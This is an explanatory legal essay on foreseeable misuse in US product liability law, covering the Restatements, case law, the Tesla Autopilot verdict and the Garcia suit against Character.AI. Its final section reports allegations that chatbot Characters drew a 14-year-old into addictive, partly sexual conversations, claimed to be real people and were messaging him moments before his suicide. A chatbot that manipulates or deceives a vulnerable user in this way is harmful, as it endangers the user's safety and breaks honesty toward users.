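# Foreseeable misuse in US product liability law and its application to AI

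## What foreseeable misuse means in American product liability law

American product liability law lets people injured by a product claim money from the businesses that made or sold it. Foreseeable misuse is a use that the maker did not intend but could reasonably have expected, such as when someone stands on a kitchen chair to change a bulb or a toddler drinks furniture polish. Broadly, a maker can be liable when a defective product causes harm in such a use, but is not liable for uses it had no reason to expect. Judges developed the idea in cases about cars, tools and household goods. More recently, families have raised it in lawsuits over AI chatbots. In those suits, according to *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* (O'Neill and Damsky, 2025), courts must also decide whether software counts as a product.

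### Who sues whom

The plaintiff is typically the injured user, a bystander, or the family of someone who died. The defendant can be anyone in the business of selling the product, usually the manufacturer but sometimes a component maker or the shop. The two sides need not have dealt with each other.

An injured plaintiff must show that the product had one of three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's intended design, such as one cracked bottle in a batch of sound ones. A design defect is a danger in the design itself, so every unit has it. The third kind, failure to warn, is a missing or inadequate warning or instruction. Arguments about misuse mostly arise in design and warning cases, because those plaintiffs often claim that the maker should have thought harder about how people really behave.

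Plaintiffs often plead both negligence and strict liability. Negligence depends on whether the company's conduct fell short of the care a reasonable company would have taken. Under strict liability, the seller pays if a defect in the product caused the harm, even if the seller took all possible care. The difference matters a lot for the cracked bottle, because a spotless record of quality control is a defense only to the negligence claim. It matters much less for designs and warnings, because it is hard to call a design defective without asking what a sensible company would have done instead.

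Nearly all product liability law is state law, and the states differ. The closest they have to a common text is the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American common law by the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. A Restatement binds a court only if that court adopts it. The vast majority of states adopted the strict liability rule in the Restatement (Second) of 1965, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, but their rules have since diverged. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half have dropped or restricted the consumer-expectations test, under which a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014), Pennsylvania's courts declined to adopt the Restatement (Third),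 the ALI's 1998 revision.

### What the Restatements provide

According to In Compliance Magazine, when the California Supreme Court launched modern strict liability in 1963, it limited the maker's liability to a product "unsafe for its intended use." Read literally, that would free a maker from liability whenever a customer used the product in a way the maker hadn't intended. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) followed two years later. Under it, a business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" is liable for the physical harm that results, provided the product reaches the user without substantial change. The rule doesn't mention misuse, which the American Law Institute addressed in the official comments.

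Under comment h, a product that is safe for normal handling and consumption is not defective, so the seller is not liable if a customer is injured knocking a bottle against a radiator to get the cap off, or if a child falls ill from eating too much candy. But a seller who has reason to anticipate danger from a particular use may have to warn of it, and a product sold without that warning is defective. The ALI's example was a drug that is safe only in limited doses.

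Under comment n, a user who fails to notice a defect, or to guard against the chance of one, can still bring a strict liability claim, but a user who knows of the danger and unreasonably goes ahead cannot. Comment n doesn't address the many users who do neither and simply handle the product badly. Oregon's Supreme Court faced this problem in *Findlay v. Copeland Lumber Company* (1973), a suit over a ladder, and refused to treat every instance of slight negligence as "abnormal" use under comment h.

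In the Restatement (Third), the ALI made foreseeability part of the definition of a defect. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design (a practicable, safer one that the maker could have chosen) would have reduced or avoided "the foreseeable risks of harm", and omitting it left the product not reasonably safe. Section 2(c) applies the same formula to warnings. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998) explains that the ALI left the term "strict liability" out of its general rule because it had concluded that true strict liability does not readily fit design and warning claims.

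Comment m to section 2 limits liability to uses that a court can reasonably expect a seller to foresee, and it does not require sellers to take precautions against every conceivable abuse. Adler and Popper (2019), in *The Misuse of Product Misuse*, treat this as an attempt to confine liability to intended uses. That reading seems too harsh, because the comment excludes unforeseeable uses, and many unintended uses are foreseeable.

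Under comment p, courts must consider foreseeable misuse when deciding whether the maker should have chosen a safer design. But some conduct is so unreasonable, unusual and costly to avoid that the maker has no duty to design or warn against it. In the ALI's illustration, a man climbs the back of a wooden chair to reach a high shelf and falls when the top bar breaks, and his claim fails.

The ALI had also used a chair in 1965, in a comment on negligence (section 395, comment k), to make nearly the opposite point, that a chairmaker may reasonably expect someone to stand on a chair. Surely a chairmaker can also foresee someone climbing the back. The man in the later example loses because it would be unreasonable to make furniture companies build chairs for that use, which suggests that "reasonably foreseeable" is partly a judgment about cost and blame as well as a prediction.

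Even if a user's claim survives comment p, section 17 allows a court to reduce the damages when the user's lack of ordinary care combined with the defect to cause the harm. The reduction follows the state's general rules on comparative fault, which divide responsibility by percentage among everyone who contributed to the harm. Unlike comment n, section 17 gives no special protection to a user who merely failed to notice the defect.

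### Four places where misuse can enter a case

Suppose the owner of a lawn mower reaches under the housing to clear wet grass while the engine is running, and loses a finger. Adler, a former commissioner of the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission, and Popper class this kind of conduct as risky but completely predictable. The manufacturer's lawyers can raise it at four points, which differ in who has to prove what and in how the conduct affects the claim.

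The company can first argue that the mower was not defective because it was safe for every use the company should have planned for. Fischer (1979) regards negating the defect as the normal role of misuse in product litigation. In a negligence claim, the company can similarly argue that it had no duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care, with respect to the misuse. Defect and duty are part of the plaintiff's case, so the plaintiff ordinarily carries the burden of proof on them.

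If the mower should have had a guard and didn't, the plaintiff must still prove that the missing guard was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to impose liability. The company can argue that the owner's act was a superseding cause, a later act so unforeseeable that it relieves the company of responsibility. The company generally has to prove this, though some courts treat the question as part of the plaintiff's proof of causation.

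Many states also recognise misuse as a separate defence, which defeats the whole claim if the defendant pleads and proves it. In substance, this defence often repeats the argument about superseding cause. Ordinary carelessness should not be enough to establish it. As Adler and Popper insist, "unreasonable" does not mean "unforeseeable", and putting a hand under a running mower, for example, is unreasonable but foreseeable.

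Misuse can still reduce the damages. The company has to prove only that the owner was careless and that the carelessness contributed to the injury, and the jury then assigns each side a percentage of the fault. Adler and Popper cite a suit over sauna equipment in which a federal appeals court upheld a reduction because the user's misuse made him 35 per cent negligent. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still follow the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a plaintiff's own carelessness can defeat a negligence claim entirely.

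The ALI did not try to impose one allocation of these burdens. Comment p leaves the matter to each state.

### California's instruction and two statutes

California's standard jury instruction on product misuse, CACI 1245, requires the defendant to prove that someone misused or modified the product after it left the defendant's hands, in a way "so highly extraordinary" that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. Under the notes to *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, the plaintiff only has to produce evidence that the injury happened during an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, and the burden of proving misuse then shifts to the defendant. Misuse that was a substantial factor in the injury can still lower the award through comparative fault, under the notes to *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2009). Mondaq's *Products Liability Update* (2012)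 reports that the committee behind the instructions had struggled for several years with inconsistent cases that required both parties to prove or disprove misuse.

Michigan has a statute instead. Under section 2947(2) of the Michigan Legislature's *Revised Judicature Act of 1961*, a manufacturer or seller is not liable for harm caused by misuse "unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable." The next sentence is arguably more important in practice, because it makes whether there was misuse, and whether it was foreseeable, "legal issues to be resolved by the court." A judge, not a jury, therefore decides both issues.

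The Michigan Supreme Court interpreted those words in *Steven Iliades v. Dieffenbacher North America Inc* (2018). Iliades had reached inside a 500-ton press to pick up moulded rubber parts, and the press began its automatic cycle and trapped him. The court held that foreseeability depends on whether the manufacturer knew or should have known of the misuse, not on whether Iliades had been grossly negligent. A plaintiff who shows that the misuse was foreseeable must still prove a defect. In a later Michigan case, a driver got out of a Ford with the engine running and the transmission in drive, the vehicle rolled into a pond, and two passengers drowned. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*, the trial court thought misuse was open to dispute but ruled for Ford because the plaintiff had not established a design or warning defect, and the appeals court agreed.

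Indiana is friendlier to manufacturers than California is. Its statute, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Indiana Code Title 34. Civil Law and Procedure § 34-20-6-4*, allows the defence when "a cause" of the harm is a misuse "not reasonably expected by the seller" at the time of sale. The misuse can be one cause among several, whereas a Californian defendant must show that it was the sole cause. Lawyers had traditionally treated misuse in Indiana as a matter of comparative fault, but the state Supreme Court held in *Campbell Hausfeld v. Johnson* (2018) that it is a complete defence, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *DTCI* column. Johnson had used a power tool without proper safety glasses, and with a cutting disc that had no guard and too low a speed rating. According to a summary by Codie Ross, a lawyer, the court thought that a manufacturer should not have to expect a user to disregard the instructions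 on all three points. A Californian jury, looking for something "highly extraordinary", might well have disagreed, because people often skip instructions.

### How much must the maker foresee?

In February 1964, Erling Larsen had a head-on collision while driving a Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan, and the impact pushed the steering shaft back into his head. He claimed that the steering had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. General Motors argued that the intended use of cars is transport and doesn't include collisions, whether or not the company could foresee them. The Eighth Circuit rejected that argument in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), although another federal appeals court had accepted it two years earlier in *Evans v. General Motors*. The Eighth Circuit cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident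 that injures or kills someone, and called collisions "statistically inevitable".

The ruling rests only on negligence, and the judges declined to rule on strict liability. They also held that General Motors could be liable only for injury beyond what Larsen would probably have suffered in a better-designed Corvair. Because the trial court had thrown out the case before trial, they assumed that the design was defective. Still, the court that had decided *Evans* abandoned that decision in 1977.

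Shelby Leleux's conduct was more unusual than anyone's in *Larsen*. At about five in the morning on June 6, 1976, after drinking since nine the previous evening, he drove his new Mercury Cougar down a Louisiana back road at 100 to 105 miles per hour. After about six minutes the tread came off the left rear tyre. The car hit a concrete culvert, killing him and badly injuring his passenger. Goodyear had designed and tested the tyres for a maximum safe speed of about 85 miles per hour, and Ford, which knew of the mismatch, had put them on a car with a 425-horsepower engine. The owner's manual said that continuous driving above 90 required high-speed tyres, but not whether the car had them.

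Ford argued misuse and lost in the Fifth Circuit's *LeBouef v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company* (1980). Louisiana law at the time made a manufacturer liable for dangers in "normal use", and the court read that to include every reasonably foreseeable use. Ford had marketed the car's power to young drivers, and the judges wrote that it would be "blinking reality" to hold that the company could not expect some of them to speed. The driver, Leleux, was negligent in speeding and had helped cause the crash, but under Louisiana's strict liability rules that did not bar the claim. The danger was also not obvious, because few people would know that the tread might peel off, even though everyone knows that speeding is risky.

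By contrast, the plaintiff lost in the Seventh Circuit's *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967). A speeding Chevrolet had struck the plaintiff's car from behind, and the plaintiff blamed General Motors for building a car that could go so fast. Speeding was no harder to foresee in 1967 than in 1976, but *Schemel* came from the court that had decided *Evans*, and the plaintiff could not point to a hidden fault like Ford's tyres. Louisiana's legislature has since narrowed the state's test to uses that a maker should expect "of an ordinary person in the same or similar circumstances", as the Fifth Circuit later explained, so *LeBouef* is a better guide to the idea of foreseeable misuse than to current Louisiana law.

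The judges in *LeBouef* asked the general question of whether owners would sometimes drive faster than 85 miles per hour, rather than the specific question of whether Ford should have foreseen a drunk driver speeding to a dance before dawn. The dispute in *Moran v. Faberge* (1975), decided by the Maryland Court of Appeals, was over which kind of question to ask.

In June 1969, Nancy Moran, aged 17, and a 15-year-old friend were in a basement with a lit, unscented candle. To scent it, the friend poured Fabergé's Tigress cologne onto the candle below the flame. The resulting fire burned Moran's neck and breasts. The cologne was about 82 per cent alcohol, and a flame could ignite its vapour at 73°F, roughly the temperature that evening. Fabergé officials knew the cologne could be dangerous near a flame, and the company put a warning on the aerosol version but not on the bottle.

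The jury awarded Moran $27,000, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, and the Maryland Court of Special Appeals agreed with the judge in *Moran v. Williams* (1974). That court asked whether Fabergé should have foreseen that two teenage girls would try to scent a burning candle with cologne, and the answer to that question is obviously no. The Court of Appeals instead required only that the harm fall within "a general field of danger" that the company should have anticipated. Flames and cologne are both normal in a home, and a woman might light a cigarette beside an open bottle or knock the bottle onto a candle on her dressing table. The court found this sufficient and restored the verdict.

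Judge O'Donnell, dissenting, accepted that a maker need not foresee the exact sequence of events. But he argued that in all the majority's precedents, the use itself had been foreseeable. In one, the makers of a furniture polish that killed a baby had known of 32 earlier cases of children swallowing it. By contrast, there had been no accidents with Tigress in 27 years, and nobody had ever suggested using it on candles. He would have required a warning about spilling cologne on a candle while dressing, but not about deliberately pouring it on.

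His worry about the majority's approach is serious, because almost any accident is foreseeable if described loosely enough. The narrow approach has the opposite problem, because no one could have predicted an accident described in full detail. A court cannot use foreseeability itself to choose between the descriptions. The deciding factors in *Moran* seem to have been that the precaution cost next to nothing, "some more printing to a label", and that the same few words would have served the smoker, the clumsy dresser and the girl with the candle. The broad description also left the decision with the jury, which had already found for Moran. Under a statute like Michigan's, a judge would have decided the question.

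## How misuse is weighed in design and warning claims, with Tesla's Autopilot as the tried example

### Two tests for a defective design

To decide whether a design is defective, courts use the consumer-expectations test, the risk-utility test, or some mixture of them.

Under the consumer-expectations test, which comes from section 402A, the jury compares the product with what an ordinary consumer would expect in both intended and foreseeable uses. The plaintiff doesn't have to show how the maker could have made the product safer. The test works well for familiar products such as ladders and bottles, but less well for complicated machinery, because most people have no particular expectations about it. It also tends to favour the maker when the danger is obvious, because consumers don't expect a product such as a bare saw blade to be safe.

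Under the risk-utility test, the jury compares the harm that a safer design would have prevented with that design's added expense and lost usefulness. Section 2(b) of the ALI's Restatement (Third) makes this the general test for design defects and requires the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. The plaintiff does not have to build a prototype, but will usually have to pay an engineer to testify that the safer version was practicable when the company sold the product.

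A hypothetical example shows how misuse enters the calculation. A company sells a million hedge trimmers, and 1 per cent of buyers misuse theirs once. One misuse in 1,000 causes an injury costing $500,000. The 10,000 misuses therefore cause ten injuries and $5 million of harm, or $5 per trimmer sold. A $2 guard on each trimmer would prevent 80 per cent of the injuries, saving $4 per trimmer. Because the guard costs less than the harm it prevents, a trimmer without it is defective.

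If the guard also gets in the way and users lose $3 worth of usefulness, its full cost is $5. That is more than the $4 it saves, so the company may leave it off. The company may also leave off the original $2 guard if only 0.1 per cent of buyers misuse the trimmer, because the expected harm drops to 50 cents and the guard saves only 40 cents. The $2 guard breaks even at a misuse rate of 0.5 per cent.

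So a company can foresee a misuse and still be entitled to do nothing about it, if the misuse is rare enough or the remedy clumsy enough. Real juries never get figures this exact, and the usefulness of a product is especially hard to put a dollar value on.

In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), an asbestos suit, the Florida Supreme Court refused to adopt the ALI's requirement. A plaintiff in Florida may offer evidence of a safer design but doesn't have to. The court reasoned in part that manufacturers create consumers' expectations through their marketing, and that a test based only on risks and benefits leaves this out. Florida courts still use the risk-utility test as an alternative.

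### What a warning can and cannot do

A maker must generally warn of a danger that it knows or should know about if users are unlikely to realise it. This includes dangers that arise only in foreseeable misuse, as with Fabergé's cologne. Warnings are so cheap that expense is rarely a defence for omitting one. A company is more likely to argue that nobody needed the warning or that it would have made no difference.

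Under comment j to section 402A, a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and heed it, and a product that is safe if they do is not defective. Many courts have since also applied the presumption in plaintiffs' favor. If the seller gave no adequate warning, these courts presume that the user would have heeded one, and the seller has to produce evidence to the contrary. Without this presumption, the family of a user who died would often be unable to prove what the user would have done.

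A company has no duty to warn of an obvious danger. A user who never read the label usually cannot base a claim on its wording, because better wording would also have gone unread. But that reasoning doesn't apply to a claim that the company put the label where nobody would see it.

In the Restatement (Third), the ALI rejected the literal reading of comment j, which would let a company excuse almost any design with a warning in the manual. Under comment l to section 2, a company that can reasonably design a danger out of a product must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk. Suppose a warning on the hedge trimmer persuades a quarter of the misusers to stop. The expected harm falls from $5 to $3.75, and the $2 guard would still prevent $3 of it, so the company still has to fit the guard. If the warning persuaded nine in ten, only 50 cents of expected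 harm would remain, and the guard would no longer be worth its price. The result therefore depends largely on how people respond to warnings, which was a central issue in the suit over Tesla's Autopilot.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida, a few miles from his home. Judge Beth Bloom, who presided over the resulting suit in a federal trial court in Florida, recounted the events in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), separating the agreed facts from the disputed ones.

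McGee had switched on Autopilot, which steers the car within its lane and uses cruise control to keep its distance from the car ahead. The industry classifies it as a "Level 2" system, meaning the driver must keep watching the road and stay ready to take over. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62, with the automatic steering still on. Then he dropped his phone and reached down to pick it up.

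The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible alert and did not brake. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and hadn't been looking. He later acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away.

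In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for not paying attention. A lockout lasted only until the end of the drive, so McGee would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and turn Autopilot on again. This took him two and a half minutes on average. On the day of the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one chime away from a second lockout that day.

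Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that the company should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. According to the owner's manual, the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software allowed it on roads like this one. The plaintiffs also criticized Tesla for monitoring drivers by measuring the force of their hands on the wheel, because a driver can keep a hand on the wheel while looking at the floor. Finally, they argued that a car that had detected the obstacles should have sounded an alarm or braked.

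Tesla had good reason to expect that drivers would misuse Autopilot. After a fatal crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattention. Tesla did not respond. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (about 7 per cent) thought the car could drive itself. According to Marquette Law School, every fatal Autopilot crash had involved a distracted driver.

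### Driver misuse in the June 2025 order

Tesla asked for summary judgment, which a court grants without a trial when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Bloom therefore had to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour and decide only what a jury could find, not what happened. She dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design, and the negligent misrepresentation claim because the plaintiffs themselves had not relied on anything Tesla said. The design and warning claims went to trial.

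Bloom set out both design tests but did not rule under each separately. The consumer-expectations test mattered most to the argument about braking. Tesla objected that the plaintiffs could not name any other vehicle that would have done what they wanted. Bloom held that under *Aubin* they didn't have to, as long as a reasonable consumer in McGee's position would have expected the car to warn him or brake in time. Tesla had done a lot to create such expectations. In 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the radar would detect any dense object in the car's path, even "an alien spaceship", and that Autopilot would probably be able to stop the car completely.

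Bloom's reasoning about unsuitable roads was closer to risk-utility. Tesla complained that the plaintiffs were calling Autopilot defective "because it does not prevent drivers from being irresponsible." Bloom did not treat the possibility of misuse alone as a defect, but Alan Moore, an engineer testifying for the plaintiffs, had pointed to evidence that Tesla could easily have limited the misuse and chose not to. The car could identify the type of road from its GPS, and General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable highways. Tesla replied that Super Cruise needed stricter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Bloom left this reasonable distinction to the jury. Still, Tesla already disabled automatic steering if the driver's seat belt was unfastened or a door was open, so it did not leave every safety decision to the driver.

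The plaintiffs' case on causation was weaker. Their experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and Moore accepted that other drivers run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Moore thought a one-week suspension after each lockout would have prevented the crash, either because McGee would have had no Autopilot that day or because the threat of suspension would have made him more careful. He based the second point partly on undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Tesla answered that a different policy would have changed the timing of all McGee's lockouts, so nobody could know whether he would have been suspended on the day of the crash. Bloom called this argument persuasive but held that expert evidence has to be reliable, not certain. She also noted that Tesla had since introduced such a suspension.

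She then rejected Tesla's argument that McGee was indisputably the only cause. An injury can have several proximate causes, and the plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. If a jury accepted that evidence, McGee's inattention would be one of the dangers that made the design defective, and Tesla could not easily call it a superseding cause.

On the warning claim, Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. Bloom asked instead whether it was obvious that a driver should not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. As in *Moran*, the result depended heavily on how the judge described the danger, although here the more specific description favoured the plaintiffs. A jury could find that the danger was not obvious, given the name "Autopilot" and Musk's public claims. McGee testified that he knew he was responsible for driving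 safely, but that he thought of the system as a "copilot" that would "avoid crashes".

Messages on the car's screen told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so under Florida law they were instructions rather than warnings. The owner's manual repeatedly mentioned death, but McGee had never read it, which would normally defeat a warning claim in Florida. This claim survived because Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other expert, testified that the electronic manual was hard to access, so a jury might blame Tesla for McGee's failure to read it.

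This is perhaps the least convincing part of the order. McGee testified that he would probably have expected the car to stop even if he had read the manual. The plaintiffs used this testimony to argue that the manual's warnings were too weak, but it also suggests that making the warnings easier to find would not have prevented the crash.

### The verdict

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable and put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on the company. McGee was not a defendant, having already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. The total compensation came to about $129 million, of which Tesla owed only its own share:

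- 33 per cent of $129 million is about $42.6 million.
- Adding $200 million in punitive damages makes about $243 million.

More than four-fifths of the money was therefore meant to punish Tesla. To win punitive damages in a Florida car case, plaintiffs must show by clear and convincing evidence that the maker had a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". Bloom had let the jury consider such damages because investigators had warned Tesla about the misuse, and Tesla could have restricted Autopilot but had not. Evidence that a company foresaw a misuse can thus expose it to punitive damages as well as liability.

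It also mattered that the victims were bystanders. According to Marquette Law School, a driver who sued Tesla after a similar crash and was found 67 per cent at fault would collect nothing in most states.

Tesla had won earlier trials by blaming drivers. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb while on Autopilot. That October, a jury in Riverside County, California, found no manufacturing defect in a Model 3 that had left a highway and hit a tree, killing its owner, Micah Lee. Other cases never reached a jury. The family of Walter Huang, who died while playing a game on his phone with Autopilot on, settled with Tesla just before trial.

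### Tesla's challenge

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries, that the car was not defective, and that it had no duty to warn but had given extensive warnings anyway. It also argued that Bloom should not have let the jury hear Musk's statements.

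To have the verdict overturned, Tesla needed to show that no reasonable jury could have held it even partly responsible. McGee was speeding, looking at the floor and ignoring a stop sign, which clearly supports Tesla's argument that he was the sole cause, but the jury had already put most of the blame on him. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

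Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In the supporting *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the business federation and its allies argue that the plaintiffs wanted features that were neither standard in 2019 nor expected by ordinary consumers. They rely on a Florida statute that requires juries to judge a design by the state of the art when the maker built the product. They add that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake needlessly, and the car behind may then hit it.

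The point about false braking is good, and corresponds to the $3 of lost usefulness in the hedge trimmer example. But it doesn't address the complaint about unsuitable roads, because restricting where drivers can turn on Autopilot would not cause false braking. The statute is also less helpful to Tesla than it looks, because it refers to the state of "scientific and technical knowledge", not to what most carmakers were doing, and Tesla's own expert had admitted that the company could have restricted Autopilot in 2019. The brief also asserts that McGee "overrode every safety feature", but the parties disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking.

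The punitive damages may be easier to attack. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that they have no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, calling the features "state-of-the-art". Bloom distinguished that case because hers had stronger evidence about what Tesla knew and what it and other carmakers could do.

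The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla argues that the limit should be based on the $42.6 million in compensation it actually owes. That would cap punitive damages at about $128 million and reduce the total to roughly $170 million. Basing the limit on the full $129 million in compensation would cap punitive damages at $387 million and leave the award unchanged. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with the briefs of July 9, 2026 as the latest step.

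## Suits over chatbot users' suicides, from Garcia to Raine

### The allegations in Garcia

A chatbot, unlike a Tesla, may not be a product, and families who sue over a relative's suicide must show that it is one before strict liability can help them. The first important ruling was *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided a motion to dismiss, a request to end a suit at the start. At that stage, Judge Anne Conway had to assume that the facts Megan Garcia alleged were true, and no jury ever decided whether they were.

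Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets users chat with "Characters" that imitate fictional people, celebrities and professionals such as therapists. According to the complaint, Setzer became addicted within a couple of months, mainly to Characters from *Game of Thrones*, and felt he had fallen in love with one of them. Some of the conversations were sexual. He withdrew from his family and quit the school basketball team, and a therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. He died by suicide on February 28, 2024 (the order misprints the year), moments after messaging with that Character.

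Garcia complained about both what the Characters had said to her son and how Character Technologies had designed the app. The app did not check users' ages, had no tool for reporting problems, and gave users no way to exclude indecent content. The company had also programmed the Characters with human mannerisms, such as stuttering, saying "Uhm" and appearing to type. Many claimed to be real people when asked. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over.

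### Whether a chatbot is a product

Section 402A, which Florida follows, doesn't define "product", and its examples are physical things such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The Restatement (Third) covers tangible goods, and things like electricity when people distribute and use them much as they do tangible goods. Courts have generally refused to extend either version to ideas and words. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court that covers California held that the book's contents were not a product. It thought that aeronautical charts were products and that faulty software might be.

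Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. One California judge thought Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge there treated particular features of several platforms as products. Conway followed the second approach, holding that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." She reasoned that although conversations may ultimately have harmed Setzer, Garcia alleged that the defects had made those conversations possible.

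The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction "completely nonsensical". He argues that an app's design is a form of expression, and that nobody can discuss the supposed defects without discussing what the app does. He adds that a court could not constitutionally require some of the fixes, particularly age checks. In her response to the motion, Garcia argued that the defendants were taking an "all or nothing" approach, and that something with aspects of a service can also have many aspects of a product.

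Goldman is right that a missing age check does no harm by itself, since a 14-year-old could safely use an unrestricted app about cooking. But a missing guard on a saw can be a defect even though only the blade cuts, and a court can ask whether an app should have checked ages without deciding what a Character may say. A month after Conway's order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The decision concerned only sexual material, but it rules out a categorical objection to age checks. The human mannerisms are a harder case, because expressions such as "Uhm" are part of the output.

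The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. They relied on users' right to receive speech rather than on their own right to publish it. Conway let them assert users' right but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". In her view, the defendants had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech. She drew on Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Barrett questioned whether a company that leaves a decision to an AI model has made an expressive choice of its own.

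Goldman replies that strings of words are obviously speech, and that the only real doubt is who is speaking. He is probably right, and he also points out that a concurrence isn't binding law. A ruling that the chatbot's output was speech would not have ended the case, because people can be liable for some kinds of speech, such as defamation and fraud. But it would have made claims about the content of conversations much harder to win, which gives families another reason to focus on design.

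### Duty, warnings and distress

A negligence claim also requires a duty of care. In Florida, a defendant normally has no duty to prevent someone's suicide unless it has taken custody and control of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that nobody at Character Technologies had physical custody of her son. She argued that the company's control over the app was enough, but Conway found no authority for that.

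Conway found a duty on a different basis. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation* (1992), a trenching machine struck an underground electric cable and injured the man operating it. The Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" for others. The defendant must also be in a position to control the risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers, partly because Google employees had raised concerns that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's text. Conway found that, on those allegations, releasing the app to the public was enough to create a duty.

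*McCain* also partly resolves the problem in *Moran*, where the result depended on how broadly the judges described the accident. Florida courts use the broad description to decide whether there was a duty, and ask whether the specific injury was foreseeable when they reach proximate cause. Conway's ruling on duty therefore left open whether Setzer's death was a foreseeable result of the design, and she did not consider whether he had misused the app. Misuse would have been difficult to argue, because Character.AI was rated as suitable for children of 12 and the Characters were meant to feel like real people.

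The warning claim survived on a similar basis. The defendants objected that Garcia had not alleged that she habitually read warnings or monitored her son's technology. Conway knew of no case requiring a plaintiff to allege that, and found it enough that Garcia said she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known the risks. Goldman asks whether a parent who never used the app would have seen a warning in it. That would have been a serious problem at trial, although a warning to parents in the app store might have solved it.

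Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Florida, such a claim usually requires offensive physical contact, and all of Setzer's interactions took place through electronic devices. The alleged conduct was also directed at him, and his mother was not present.

### Google's position and the settlement

Garcia sued Google, which did not make or distribute Character.AI, partly as the maker of a component. She alleged that the app's founders had built the underlying model while they worked at Google. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made that product defective and caused the harm.

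Conway let the claim against Google proceed because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had supplied computing services without which the app could not have existed. It would not have been enough for Character Technologies to have used technology similar to Google's. Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted in distributing a defective product.

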